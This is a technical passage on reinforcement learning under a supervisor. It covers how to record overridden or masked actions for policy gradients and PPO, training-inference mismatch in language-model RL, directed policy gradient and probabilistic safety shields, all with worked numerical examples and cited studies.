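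An exact correction for a whole episode multiplies the weights of all its steps. In this example, the average squared weight grows about ninefold with every step and passes three billion after ten steps. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) shows that this average governs the error of exact importance weighting and has no upper bound. Capping the weights bounds this average but introduces a bias, which can be serious. With a cap of 2 in the single-decision example, the average update becomes +0.054, which again has the wrong sign.

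Correcting each step separately avoids the huge products but ignores how unlikely the agent was to reach each state. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) analyses this problem for language models, where a single word's weight can look harmless although the current model would almost never have written the preceding text. The same can happen after a human takeover. If the agent would have copied each of five human actions with probability 0.1, it would reach the resulting state by that route once in 100,000 attempts. Even if its next action has a weight of exactly 1, the update is for a state that hardly matters when the agent acts alone.

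The designer must also know b(a). A program can output its probabilities, but a person who grabs the controls can't say how likely they were to do something else.

### What the valid records assume about the supervisor

Recording the proposed action trains the agent to maximise the return that it and the supervisor earn together. The supervisor may respond to the proposal, act at random or use information that the agent lacks, but the supervisor's behaviour must not depend directly on the agent's weights. A program that steps in whenever the agent's action probabilities are nearly equal breaks this condition, because changing the weights also changes when the program steps in, and the gradient omits that effect. A person who becomes more trusting over several weeks is less of a problem, because an on-policy algorithm soon discards old data.

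The protocol programs of Abel and colleagues relied on this kind of record, since their agent observed only the action it had attempted and what followed. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of record for a humanoid robot with 29 joints that must keep clear of a person. A learned safety filter changes the proposed action, and PPO updates the policy using the proposed action's probabilities and the return from the filtered action. The filter stays fixed during each policy update. A backup policy sometimes runs the robot to collect data about danger, and *FAITH* excludes those trajectories from the PPO update.

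Zhang and colleagues also prove that an agent that finds the best policy for the filtered system has solved the original problem of maximising return without violating safety, provided the filter meets two conditions. It must keep the robot in states from which it can stay safe, and it must not change any proposal that would do so anyway. Their own filter only approximates these conditions, so the proof doesn't cover the actual controller. In a simulated walking task, the filter kept the robot safe 99.95 per cent of the time and retained 97 per cent of the return achieved without a filter.

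Scoring the executed action under the mixed policy maximises that policy's return. The advice must be fixed before the agent draws its action, must not depend on the agent's weights, and must be recorded. A program that computes a mask for every state meets these conditions more easily than a human observer, who usually reacts to what the agent is about to do.

The mixed policy is also the wrong one to use if the supervisor replaces actions instead of masking them. With "forward" masked, the half-trained table robot turns left with probability 0.75. If the supervisor replaces "forward" with "left", the probability is 0.9, which is the robot's original 0.3 for "left" plus its 0.6 for "forward". The score must use the probability that the agent and supervisor together produce the executed action, which depends on how the supervisor intervenes.

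*Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this for any fixed rule that converts proposed actions into executed ones. Scoring the executed action under its own distribution is correct on average and never noisier than scoring the proposed one. The paper covers continuous controls, where a policy often samples values outside the permitted range and the environment trims them. According to the paper, the common practice of updating on the untrimmed action adds needless noise, and the other common practice, updating on the trimmed action as if the agent had chosen it, is off-policy. In a navigation task and the video game *King of Glory*, the paper's estimator substantially outperformed the standard policy gradient for choosing directions of movement. The estimator requires a known conversion rule, which a human supervisor usually can't supply,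 so recording the proposed action remains the simplest choice for human overrides.

Deleting every overridden step introduces a new bias if the agent's proposal triggered the override. Suppose the robot proposes "forward" on 60 per cent of steps at the edge of the table, the supervisor blocks it each time, and every step earns a return of +1. Deleting the blocked steps leaves 40 per cent of the data, and each remaining step pushes the logit for "forward" down by 0.6. Averaged over all steps, including the deleted ones, the push is −0.24, although all outcomes were equally good. If every return were −1, the average push would be +0.24, and the robot would propose driving over the edge more often. A baseline reduces this bias but doesn't remove it in general.

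### Masking in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón (2020) examined the mixed-policy record for masks in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Game-playing agents commonly use masks to rule out illegal moves, such as walking into a wall, but earlier work had treated masking as an implementation detail.

Their example has four actions, a0 to a3, each with a logit of 1.0 and therefore a probability of 0.25. The reward is always +1. If the agent draws a0, the gradient for the four logits is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. Suppose that a2 is illegal. The program replaces its logit with a large negative number such as −100,000,000, and the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. If the agent draws a0 again, the gradient is [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The mask has rescaled the probabilities and reduced the gradient for the illegal action's logit to zero.

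In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the weights, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The computed gradient is therefore a valid policy gradient for the masked policy.

Huang and Ontañón also tested a naive version, which draws actions from the masked probabilities but scores them with the unmasked ones. In the four-action example, the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25] when the agent draws a0. Compared with the correct gradient, it pushes the illegal action down by an extra 0.25 and each legal action up by 0.083, whichever legal action the agent drew. In general, the extra term is the return multiplied by ∇log Z, where Z is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to legal actions. An accurate baseline makes this term average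 to zero at the start of each batch, which may explain why the naive version can still learn, but the term still adds noise.

The experiments used PPO to train an agent to harvest resources in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The maps ranged from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. On the largest, about 2 of the 576 squares held a unit that the agent could command, so a randomly chosen square was valid about 0.3 per cent of the time. The mask covered the choice of unit and of attack target, but not the other parts of an action. All results are averages over four training runs.

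| Map | Return, correct masking | Return, naive masking | Training needed, correct | Training needed, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 9% | 12% |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11% | 14% |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11% | 31% |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 18% | 49% |

The naive agent even did best on the smallest map, where it learned to cross to the other side for more resources, but the training it needed rose steeply with map size. Huang and Ontañón describe the correct version as needing roughly 12 per cent on every map, but they measured 18 per cent on the largest.

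The clearest difference was in the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical and grows as they separate. A change from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.037, while a change to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.37. PPO implementations usually report the divergence between the policies before and after an update, because the algorithm is meant to take small steps. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, this divergence was by far the highest under naive masking. They warn that such drastic changes might hurt performance on harder tasks, even though returns on this one were good.

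They also compared masking with penalties for invalid actions. The best penalty setting worked on the 4×4 map, but no penalised agent averaged a return above 1 on any larger map. They also trained agents with the correct mask and then removed it. Returns fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, so the agents still did useful work but selected many invalid units. This fits the zero gradient for masked actions, since steps on which an action is masked do not directly train the agent to avoid it.

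### The same mismatch in language models

Reinforcement learning for language models has the same problem even without a human supervisor. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each token, a word or part of one, is an action. Usually one program, the sampler, generates answers and another, the trainer, calculates the updates. If the sampler changes the token probabilities and the trainer doesn't make the same change, the effect is the same as that of an unrecorded override.

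**Sampling masks.** Top-p, a common sampling method, vetoes unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the kept set has a total probability of 0.9 and one token in it has a probability of 0.45. The sampler draws this token with probability 0.5, but a trainer that ignores the mask calculates 0.45. PPO and related algorithms multiply each update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so this ratio starts at 0.9 instead of 1, even though the model has not changed.

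DeepSeek (2025) explains in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 that this mismatch violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilises training. To fix it, DeepSeek stores the sampler's masks and applies them again when the trainer calculates the new probabilities. DeepSeek trains with GRPO, a relative of PPO that generates several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The company observed that top-p with stored masks kept the language of the answers consistent, but it didn't publish a comparison without them.

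Microsoft AI (2026) adopted the method for its model MAI-Thinking-1 and reported that training could diverge within a few steps without it. Reusing the masks substantially reduced the divergence between policies but required storing and reapplying them. A simpler option is to have no mask, as in the experiments reported in *Stale but Stable* (2026), which switched off top-p and similar restrictions so that the sampler could draw any token. That is reasonable for text, where an odd token does little harm, but a safety supervisor's mask has to stay on.

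The two programs can compute different probabilities for other reasons. Many large models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and small numerical differences can make the trainer select different experts from the sampler. DeepSeek records the sampler's selection and makes the trainer use it. *T1* (2026), which describes an agent that works in a computer terminal, uses the same method. *Sampler Replay* (November 2026) tries to reproduce the sampler's whole calculation inside the trainer. The importance ratios are then almost always 1, and importance weighting no longer helps. Large-scale practice has thus moved towards making the probabilities match instead of correcting for the difference afterwards.

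When a language model uses a search engine, its transcript contains both tokens it generated and tokens retrieved from web pages or documents. The retrieved tokens resemble the steps of a human takeover, because the model didn't choose them but they affect what it does next. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the search engine as part of the environment. The retrieved text stays in the transcript for the model to read, but the learning update uses only the tokens that the model generated.

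A model with seven billion parameters trained with this exclusion answered an average of 43.1 per cent of questions exactly correctly across seven question sets, compared with 34.3 per cent when trained without it. The model's own search queries remained in the update, so it could still learn when to search and what to ask for. The equivalent for a robot is to keep the proposal that led to a takeover in the update and leave out the steps that the person then controlled.

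**Solutions by a stronger model.** Sometimes the designer wants the learner to copy the outside choices. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with a method called LUFFY. For each problem, it combined seven of the model's own solutions with one by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. An importance weight divides the learner's probability for each token in DeepSeek-R1's solution by DeepSeek-R1's probability for that token. The researchers set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1, partly because the two models divide text into tokens differently. This is accurate only if DeepSeek-R1 would always write the same solution.

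With that setting, the weight is the learner's own probability π, like the 0.1 in the four-record example, and the push on a token's logit is proportional to π(1 − π). A token with probability 0.5 gets a push of 0.25, while one with probability 0.01 gets 0.0099. Training therefore mostly reinforced what the model would have written anyway and did little to teach it the unfamiliar steps it was supposed to learn. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, also collapsed.

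Yan and colleagues replaced the weight x with x/(x + 0.1), which raises the push for the unlikely token to 0.082 and lowers the push for the likely one to 0.069. The new update deliberately favours imitation, so it is no longer a correct gradient of the model's expected return. It still improved the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 6.4 points over earlier methods that learned only from the model's own solutions. A biased update can be useful when the outside choices are good and the designer wants the agent to adopt them. A safety override often gives the designer no reason to want this, because an action such as turning away from the table's edge is useful only near the edge.

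In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid importance weights, which they describe as often unstable on such data. They give the model the first part of a correct solution, exclude that part from the update and let the model finish the problem. They also train the model on the original problems without this help. If the partial solutions are correct and some optimal policy available to the model would produce them, a policy that is best on the combined set is also best on the original problems. The method reached the same training reward twice as fast as imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even counting the computation used to find the solutions. A backup policy that only steers a robot out of danger doesn't usually meet these conditions, because its actions needn't lead to the goal.

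### Setting up PPO and reading its logs

For PPO with a supervisor, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. If the supervisor responds to a proposal, store the proposed action, the agent's probability for it, and the reward and next state that really followed. Keep the executed action in a separate field for safety checks.
2. If the supervisor restricts the choice beforehand, store the mask or advice at every step, including steps on which the agent would have chosen a permitted action anyway. Store the probability after masking, and apply the same mask whenever PPO recalculates it. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) gives the matching rule for language models: the stored probabilities include every change made during sampling and the final rescaling.
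3. During a takeover, leave out of the policy update the steps on which the agent had no say, but count their rewards towards the returns of its earlier actions. If a proposal triggered the takeover, keep that proposal.
4. Keep the supervisor's rule fixed while collecting a batch. After retraining a blocker, collect new data before the next policy update.

One way to find recording errors is to recalculate the probability of every recorded action before the first update on a batch. The ratio of new to old probability should be 1 apart from rounding, so a mask forgotten in one of the two calculations shows up immediately. This check can't detect executed actions scored under the agent's own policy, because both probabilities then contain the same mistake.

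The second check is that each action's recorded probabilities should add up to roughly the number of times the action appears in the records. In 1,000 steps of the four-record example, the agent's probabilities for a2 add up to 100. A log of executed actions contains a2 1,000 times, and the mismatch reveals the error. A log of proposed actions contains it about 100 times, give or take 10. Under the mixed policy, the probabilities and the count both come to 1,000.

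A rising KL divergence during training is a warning, as it was in the strategy game, but it can also mean that the agent is learning quickly. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) separates the two causes with two ratios. The first compares the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities when both use the old weights, so any difference is a fault in the system. The second compares the current policy with the one that collected the data, so it also includes the effect of ordinary learning. *Stale but Stable* reports a normal divergence between trainer and sampler of about 0.001.

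Sudden spikes in gradient size are another sign. PPO usually limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, but not when the action turned out badly and has still become more likely. Microsoft AI traced some catastrophic spikes to this exception and added an outer limit on the ratio. DeepSeek instead discards answers with below-average rewards if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. Both measures stabilize training, but neither corrects a record that holds the wrong action.

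A log-probability of around −100,000,000 means that the recorded mask forbids the recorded action. Usually, either the mask comes from the wrong time step or the supervisor substituted the executed action after the mask was applied. Log-probabilities of exactly 0 are normal under directives, but those steps contribute nothing to the policy gradient. If four steps in five are directives and the program divides the update by the total number of steps, the agent learns at a fifth of the intended speed. Jin and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the number of tokens that the model generated itself.

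## Directed policy gradient: advice built into the agent's policy

A designer who masks actions under PPO has to store every mask and reapply it in each later calculation. Directed policy gradient, which Plisnier and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes mistakes less likely by putting the supervisor's advice inside the agent's network. The network takes the state and the advice as input and outputs a policy that combines the advice with the agent's own policy. The agent draws its action from this combined policy, so the learning rule can use the same policy to calculate the action's probability correctly. A year later, in *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier and colleagues tested the method with a backup policy, an outdated policy and a second learning algorithm as advisers.

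### Multiplying two policies

Let π_L(a | s) be the probability that the agent's learned policy gives to action a in state s, and π_H(a | s) the supervisor's advice about that action. The mixed policy is

π(a | s) = π_L(a | s) π_H(a | s) / Σ_b π_L(b | s) π_H(b | s)

The sum runs over all actions b and makes the probabilities add up to one. An action needs support from both the agent and the supervisor to become likely. The advice needn't add up to one, because any constant factor cancels, so a supervisor with no advice to give can send a one for every action.

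The formula comes from policy shaping. Griffith and colleagues estimated which action was best from the agent's rewards and, separately, from the trainer's "right" and "wrong" labels. They multiplied the two estimates because this is the optimal way to combine probabilities from independent sources. If the rewards favour an action by 3 to 1 and the labels favour it by 4 to 1, the product favours it by 12 to 1. In small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer, policy shaping beat three methods that converted the labels into reward values, provided the labels were frequent and always correct. It still improved on unaided learning when only 55 per cent of the labels were correct.

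Their agent used a form of Q-learning, so it could learn from the mixed policy's actions without correction. A policy gradient agent can't, so Plisnier and colleagues moved the multiplication into the function that the learning rule differentiates. The statistical argument for multiplying doesn't fully carry over, since a directive is a command and not an estimate.

### From the state to the action

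The 2018 network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons and works in three steps:

h = tanh(W₁s + b₁)

ŷ = σ(W₂h + b₂) ∘ π_H

y = ŷ / Σ ŷ

The first step turns the state s into 100 numbers between −1 and 1, using adjustable weights W₁ and b₁. The second step computes a score for each action, maps it to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ, and multiplies (∘) the result by the advice for that action. The third step rescales the products so they add up to 1. The agent draws its action from y, and after the episode the learning rule adjusts the weights using the logarithm of that action's entry in y.

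The advice enters after the last trainable layer, so the agent can't learn to reinterpret it and the network has no extra situations to tell apart.

### What advice does to the gradient

Taking the logarithm of the product formula, and leaving out s for brevity, gives

log π(a) = log π_L(a) + log π_H(a) − log Σ_b π_L(b) π_H(b)

The middle term doesn't depend on the agent's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The remaining gradient depends on the advice only through the last term.

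With uniform advice, π_H equals the same number P for every action. The agent's own probabilities sum to 1, so the sum in the last term equals P. The two terms containing P then cancel, leaving log π(a) = log π_L(a), and the agent learns by ordinary policy gradient.

With a directive, π_H is 1 for one action d and 0 for all others. The sum then has a single non-zero term, π_L(d), and the agent can only execute d. This gives

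log π(d) = log π_L(d) + log 1 − log π_L(d) = 0

The result is 0 whatever the weights are, so its gradient is also 0, and even a very large return doesn't change the weights. Plisnier and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a backup policy can cover large parts of the environment without disturbing what the agent learns elsewhere.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes a problem that masking prevents. An agent trained without a mask learns to avoid an action in states where it is invalid, and because the policy uses the same weights for every state, the agent also learns to avoid that action in unvisited states where it is valid. With masking, however, the agent never learns to tell valid actions from invalid ones by itself.

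With continuous actions, a projection filter inside the agent's network causes a similar loss of gradient. If the safe steering range ends at 0.4, proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.4, so a small change to either proposal doesn't change the action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) that this does more harm when the filter is inside the policy than when the agent treats it as part of the environment. With suitable corrections to the learning rule, the built-in filter matched or outperformed the external one in a range of tasks.

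Soft advice falls between these two cases. Suppose the half-trained table robot receives the advice 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, which favours turning left:

| | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Advice | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Mixed policy | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |

The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by 0.32 gives the last row. If the network computes its own probabilities with a softmax, the update to the chosen action's logit is the return times one minus the action's mixed probability. The agent therefore gets less credit for a good choice that the supervisor was already steering it towards. A left turn followed by a return of 1 raises the logit for "left" by 0.4375, compared with 0.7 without advice. Going forward against the advice, with the same return, raises the logit for "forward" by 0.625 instead of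 0.4.

Stronger advice thus makes the agent try the recommended action more often but learn less from each attempt. Suppose there are two actions, the good one returns 1 and the other returns 0, and the agent currently gives the good one a probability of only 0.01. The average push on its logit is π(1 − π), where π is its mixed probability:

| Advice for the good action | Mixed probability | Average push |
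|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no preference) | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.0097 |
| 1 (directive) | 1 | 0 |

Learning is fastest when the advice makes the agent equally likely to take the advised action or do something else. Stronger advice slows learning, and when the advised action is nearly certain, the agent learns as slowly as it would without advice. A supervisor who wants to teach a preference should therefore leave the agent a real chance of doing something else, but that chance is unacceptable if the alternative is driving off the table.

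### Five rooms and a simulated adviser

The main experiment of the 2018 paper used a grid of 29 by 27 cells divided into five rooms, with doors one cell wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and receives a reward of +100 for reaching the goal in the bottom right and -0.1 for every other cell it enters. The best route takes 54 steps and gives a total reward of 94.6. An episode ends after 500 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

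The agent chooses among five macro-actions rather than individual steps. Each macro-action is a longer movement that runs by itself. Four lead to the four doors and the fifth leads to the goal. A macro-action works only from a suitable room, such as one next to its target door. Otherwise, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell and has to choose again, so early in training it wanders through much of the grid.

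Plisnier and colleagues based the simulated adviser loosely on how a few real people had advised a learner. Before the agent made a choice, the adviser could issue a directive naming the right macro-action. In the first test it did so on 5 per cent of choices, or about 1,000 times in 1,000 episodes. A second agent received human-style reward equally often, also from a program, which gave −5 after a wrong choice and 0 after a right one. A third agent received no help.

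The advised agent earned much more than the others early on and kept its lead to the end. The reward made no detectable difference at first (p = 0.42) and brought a slight improvement towards the end (p = 0.007).

This test favours advice in two ways. First, the adviser was still active while the researchers measured returns, so it dictated the right choice one time in twenty, whatever the agent had learned. Second, a reward of 0 for a right choice has the same effect as no message, so the second agent received fewer than 1,000 messages that could change its behaviour.

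The advice could still have helped the agent learn. The agent made the other 95 per cent of choices itself, and those steps had a normal gradient. Directives brought it to the goal more often, so its own choices along the way were followed by higher returns and became more likely.

### What 700 directives could have taught

The second test compared 700 pieces of advice with 10,000 punishments. Each helper was available at every choice until its allowance ran out. When the punishments stopped, the punished agent's returns fell slightly and then levelled off. The advised agent eventually caught up and finished marginally ahead. Plisnier and colleagues conclude that human reward needs ten times as much human effort as advice does.

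However, a piece of advice provides more information than a punishment, because it identifies the right macro-action out of five, while a punishment only rules one out. If all five seem equally likely to be right beforehand, advice provides log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits and a punishment log₂(5/4) = 0.32 bits. On this measure, 700 pieces of advice provide at most 1,600 bits and 10,000 punishments at most 3,200, or about twice the information from fourteen times as many messages. Punishing is also easier, since a trainer can often see that a choice was bad without knowing the best one.

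The zero gradient makes the result harder to explain. Until the allowance ran out, the adviser gave a directive before every choice, so the gradient was zero at every step and the agent could not learn. After 700 choices, its weights should have been unchanged. On the smaller grid in *The Actor-Advisor*, the route to the goal passes through two doors. If that also holds for the larger grid, an advised episode takes three choices, and the advice lasts for about 230 episodes, during which the agent performs perfectly without learning.

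The 2018 paper describes the agent as learning faster from advice "instead of merely obeying instructions", but the 2019 paper derives the zero gradient. Neither paper discusses this conflict.

The advised agent may have learned the task alone after its adviser left, which would fit with its catching up late. If so, the 700 directives contributed nothing, and an agent without help would have done just as well given the same number of unadvised episodes. The paper compares only the two assisted agents in this test.

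Another possibility is that the agent imitated its adviser by accident. Programs often replace exact zeros with tiny positive numbers to avoid errors in divisions and logarithms. If this program did, a directive would leave a tiny gradient towards the advised action whenever the return was positive. The researchers trained the network with Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients and can turn a tiny but consistent gradient into a step of ordinary size. Comparing the weights before and after the first 700 choices would show whether this happened.

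Until someone runs that check, the 5 per cent test is the better evidence that directives help a policy gradient agent to learn.

### Backup policy and heuristic on the charging table

On the charging table, *The Actor-Advisor* used directives to apply the backup policy at the edges and a heuristic near the charging station. The heuristic made the robot turn until it was aligned and could dock. Everywhere else, the robot received a row of ones and chose freely.

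The heuristic matters because random exploration rarely finds the station. To dock, the robot must be inside a square that covers 1 per cent of the table, with its heading within 0.3 radians of the correct one, a range that includes about 10 per cent of headings. With the heuristic, the robot only has to reach the square. From its starting position, an ideal robot turns left seven times and then goes straight, taking about 110 steps in total.

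Plisnier and colleagues compared three agents. The first had no advice and learned slowly. The second had its actions overridden by the same two programs, but its learning rule used only its own policy. The third learned through the mixed policy and did best. The paper presents these results as learning curves and doesn't report how often any of the robots fell.

The comparison supports the claim that plain overriding harms a policy gradient agent, as expected mathematically when the agent's records are invalid. It doesn't show that the advice has to be inside the network, because the researchers didn't test an agent that records its own proposals, which also has a valid gradient. They also introduced the backup policy and the heuristic together, so the curves don't show how much of the benefit came from safety and how much from easier docking.

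In another experiment, the adviser was Double DQN, an off-policy variant of Q-learning, which learned the same task from stored experience and gave soft advice based on its estimates. The advised agent learned faster than PPO and A3C, another policy gradient method, both in the table task and in a smaller version of Five Rooms. It learned about as fast as Double DQN alone, though it was ahead early in training.

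### When soft advice is wrong

Plisnier and colleagues argue that a policy gradient agent can learn to ignore bad soft advice, while a value-based agent can't. Their example has one state and two actions, of which the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. The advice is 0.01 for the good action and 0.99 for the bad one. A value-based learner such as Q-learning normally keeps exploring by choosing at random now and then. Suppose it has learned the task and takes the bad action with probability 0.001. The mixed policy then takes it with probability

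(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) = 0.09

The paper gives this as 10 per cent. A converged policy gradient agent gives the bad action a probability of 0, and 0 times 0.99 is still 0, so the advice has no effect.

The argument compares a learner that has finished with one that never stops exploring. If the value-based learner gradually reduced its exploration to zero, it would end up ignoring the advice too. A softmax policy, for its part, approaches a probability of 0 but never reaches it. The advice multiplies the odds of the bad action by 99, and the agent has to become extremely confident to outweigh that:

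| Agent's own probability of the bad action | Probability with the advice |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 |

An untrained agent under this advice takes the good action once in a hundred attempts, so it has few chances to learn that the advice is wrong. With small learning steps, going from 1 per cent good choices to 50 per cent takes as long on average as going from 50 per cent to 99. An unadvised agent starts at 50 per cent, so the bad advice doubles the training needed to reach 99 per cent. During the first half of that training, most of the agent's choices are bad, which is tolerable in a maze but not when a bad choice can break a machine.

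Plisnier and colleagues believe that an agent can more easily ignore less decisive advice, and they tested mild advice. An agent first learned to cross a five-room grid. Its policy then advised a new agent in a grid where two doors had moved, so the advice was wrong in some places. To limit the old policy's influence, the researchers added 1 to each of its probabilities. Where the old policy was certain, the recommended move got a value of 2 and the other three got 1, which raises an untrained agent's probability of making that move from 0.25 to 0.4. The advised agent learned much faster than a new agent without advice. An agent that continued with the old policy's weights had great difficulty adjusting.

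This is the best evidence that wrong soft advice can be harmless, but it covers only weak advice. The 2018 simulation had a setting for how often the adviser was wrong, but neither reported test varied it. The agent can't ignore a wrong directive and can only learn to avoid the states where it applies.

Designers can also turn a rule of thumb into a mask that allows a range of actions. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) let an agent choose only actions within a set distance of the one a heuristic suggests, such as order quantities close to a manager's usual figure. Masks based on heuristics considerably improved the scheduling of cars in a simulated paint shop. In a power management task with a limited number of switch-offs, the agent never learned to manage the load without a mask.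 But an agent cannot learn to overrule a mask, and the study found that overly restrictive masks can lead to worse results.

### Later uses of the product

The inventors soon combined the product of the two policies with off-policy learners. In *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) trained one simulated robot with eight proximity sensors and used its policy to advise a second robot that had only a camera. The second robot could multiply the policies when it acted, learn to imitate the adviser, or do both. Multiplying alone worked best, closely followed by doing both, although the averages cover just three runs. Plisnier and colleagues remark that an agent "which actions are simply overridden" doesn't actively learn to imitate its adviser.

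Directed policy gradient requires a finite list of actions, because its network has one output per action and multiplies each by the advice. *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2023) handles continuous actions by drawing many candidates from the agent's policy and picking one at random, with more weight on those to which the adviser gave higher probability. The method was used to control the motors of three simulated air compressors, with controllers from similar machines as advisers, and it worked better than starting from an old controller. The learner was again off-policy, so it did not need the probability of the final choice. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) also works with any off-policy algorithm, which it combines with a network trained on human feedback.

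Work on safety kept the idea of passing the gradient through the product. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replaced the advice with the estimated probability that each action is safe:

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b P(safe | s, b) π(b | s)

A small logic program calculates these probabilities from sensor readings and written rules. For example, if a sensor reading gives a 0.8 probability of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 0.9 probability that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash, then accelerating has a 0.72 probability of causing a crash and a 0.28 probability of being safe. A shield that only accepts or rejects actions would have to round the sensor reading to 0 or 1 first.

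Suppose the half-trained table robot again has a 0.28 chance of being safe if it goes forward, while both turns are certainly safe. Its probabilities of going forward and of making each turn change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.30, 0.53 and 0.18, which raises the chance of a safe action from 57 to 79 per cent. Yang and colleagues prove that their shield never makes a policy less safe by the program's own estimates. But like other soft advice, it doesn't guarantee safety. About one step in five would still be dangerous here, and the risk could be higher with a more confident agent.

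Yang and colleagues therefore add a second term to the learning rule. This term, −log P(safe | s) for the shielded policy, penalises the agent for making risky actions likely. The program evaluates all available actions, so the agent can learn that an action is risky without trying it. But if the program is certain about every action, the shielded policy is completely safe and the penalty is zero. The agent then learns no more about the forbidden actions than it would from an ordinary mask.

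They tested the method in two grid games and a car-racing game, with five training runs for each setting. With perfect sensors, it caused 50 per cent fewer safety violations than unshielded PPO and 26 per cent fewer than a shield that rejects unsafe actions, at similar or slightly higher returns. Using both terms of the learning rule led to fewer violations than using either alone. Some of the advantage over the rejecting shield may come from better records, since Yang and colleagues say such shields score executed actions under the agent's unshielded policy. In the racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield, because its sensors didn't account for the car's momentum.

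Looking further ahead reduces this problem, but computing time rises quickly. In the version of Pac-Man that Yang and colleagues used, checking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations by about 30 per cent. Evaluating the program took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the one-step version to groups of agents.

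*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long calculation by having the agent choose among options, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction. A second network learns from experience how likely each option is to stay safe throughout. For instance, ten steps that are each safe with probability 0.95 are all safe with probability 0.60. The same product formula then makes the agent less likely to choose risky options.

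In a simulated town where the agent sometimes kept moving in its previous direction regardless of the action it chose, shielded options reduced violations by 75 per cent compared with the one-step shield. Training the second network in advance raised the reduction to 98 per cent. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach its destination, while agents with options did, whether shielded or not, so the success came from choosing whole manoeuvres. The shield made the options safer, cutting violations by 87 per cent compared with unshielded options when its network learned during training.

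## Whether the agent should be penalised, and what happens when the supervisor leaves

A policy gradient agent learns nothing about the actions that a mask or directive rules out. If the supervisor instead replaces an action after the agent proposes it, and the record holds the proposal, the agent does learn about that action, but perhaps the wrong thing. The table robot proposed driving over the edge, the backup policy turned it round, and the episode ended well. Without a penalty for the override, the agent may keep making the same proposal. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every override, but too high a penalty can keep the agent away from every place where overrides happen, including places it has to pass through to do its task.

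### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the robot is at the edge of the table, facing it. If it proposes going forward, the backup policy turns it towards the middle and it docks 20 steps later. If it chooses its own turns, it takes a clumsier route and docks after 30 steps. Docking gives a reward of 100, discounted by one per cent per step, so the return is 100 × 0.99²⁰ = 81.8 with the override and 74.0 without it. The robot therefore gets a higher return by proposing to drive off the table, unless the override carries a penalty of more than 7.8. If the backup policy takes five steps to make the turn and each step is penalised, about 1.6 per step is enough.

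This gap exists only because the robot steers worse than the backup policy. Once it can make the same turns itself, both choices return 81.8, and any positive penalty makes proposing "forward" the worse choice, though the robot learns slowly from a tiny penalty. If the robot proposes "forward" with probability 0.6 and the choices differ only by a penalty c, the average gradient on the logit for "forward" is −0.6 × 0.4 × c = −0.24c. With c = 0.1, that gradient is easily lost in the noise of returns that range from 0 to 100.

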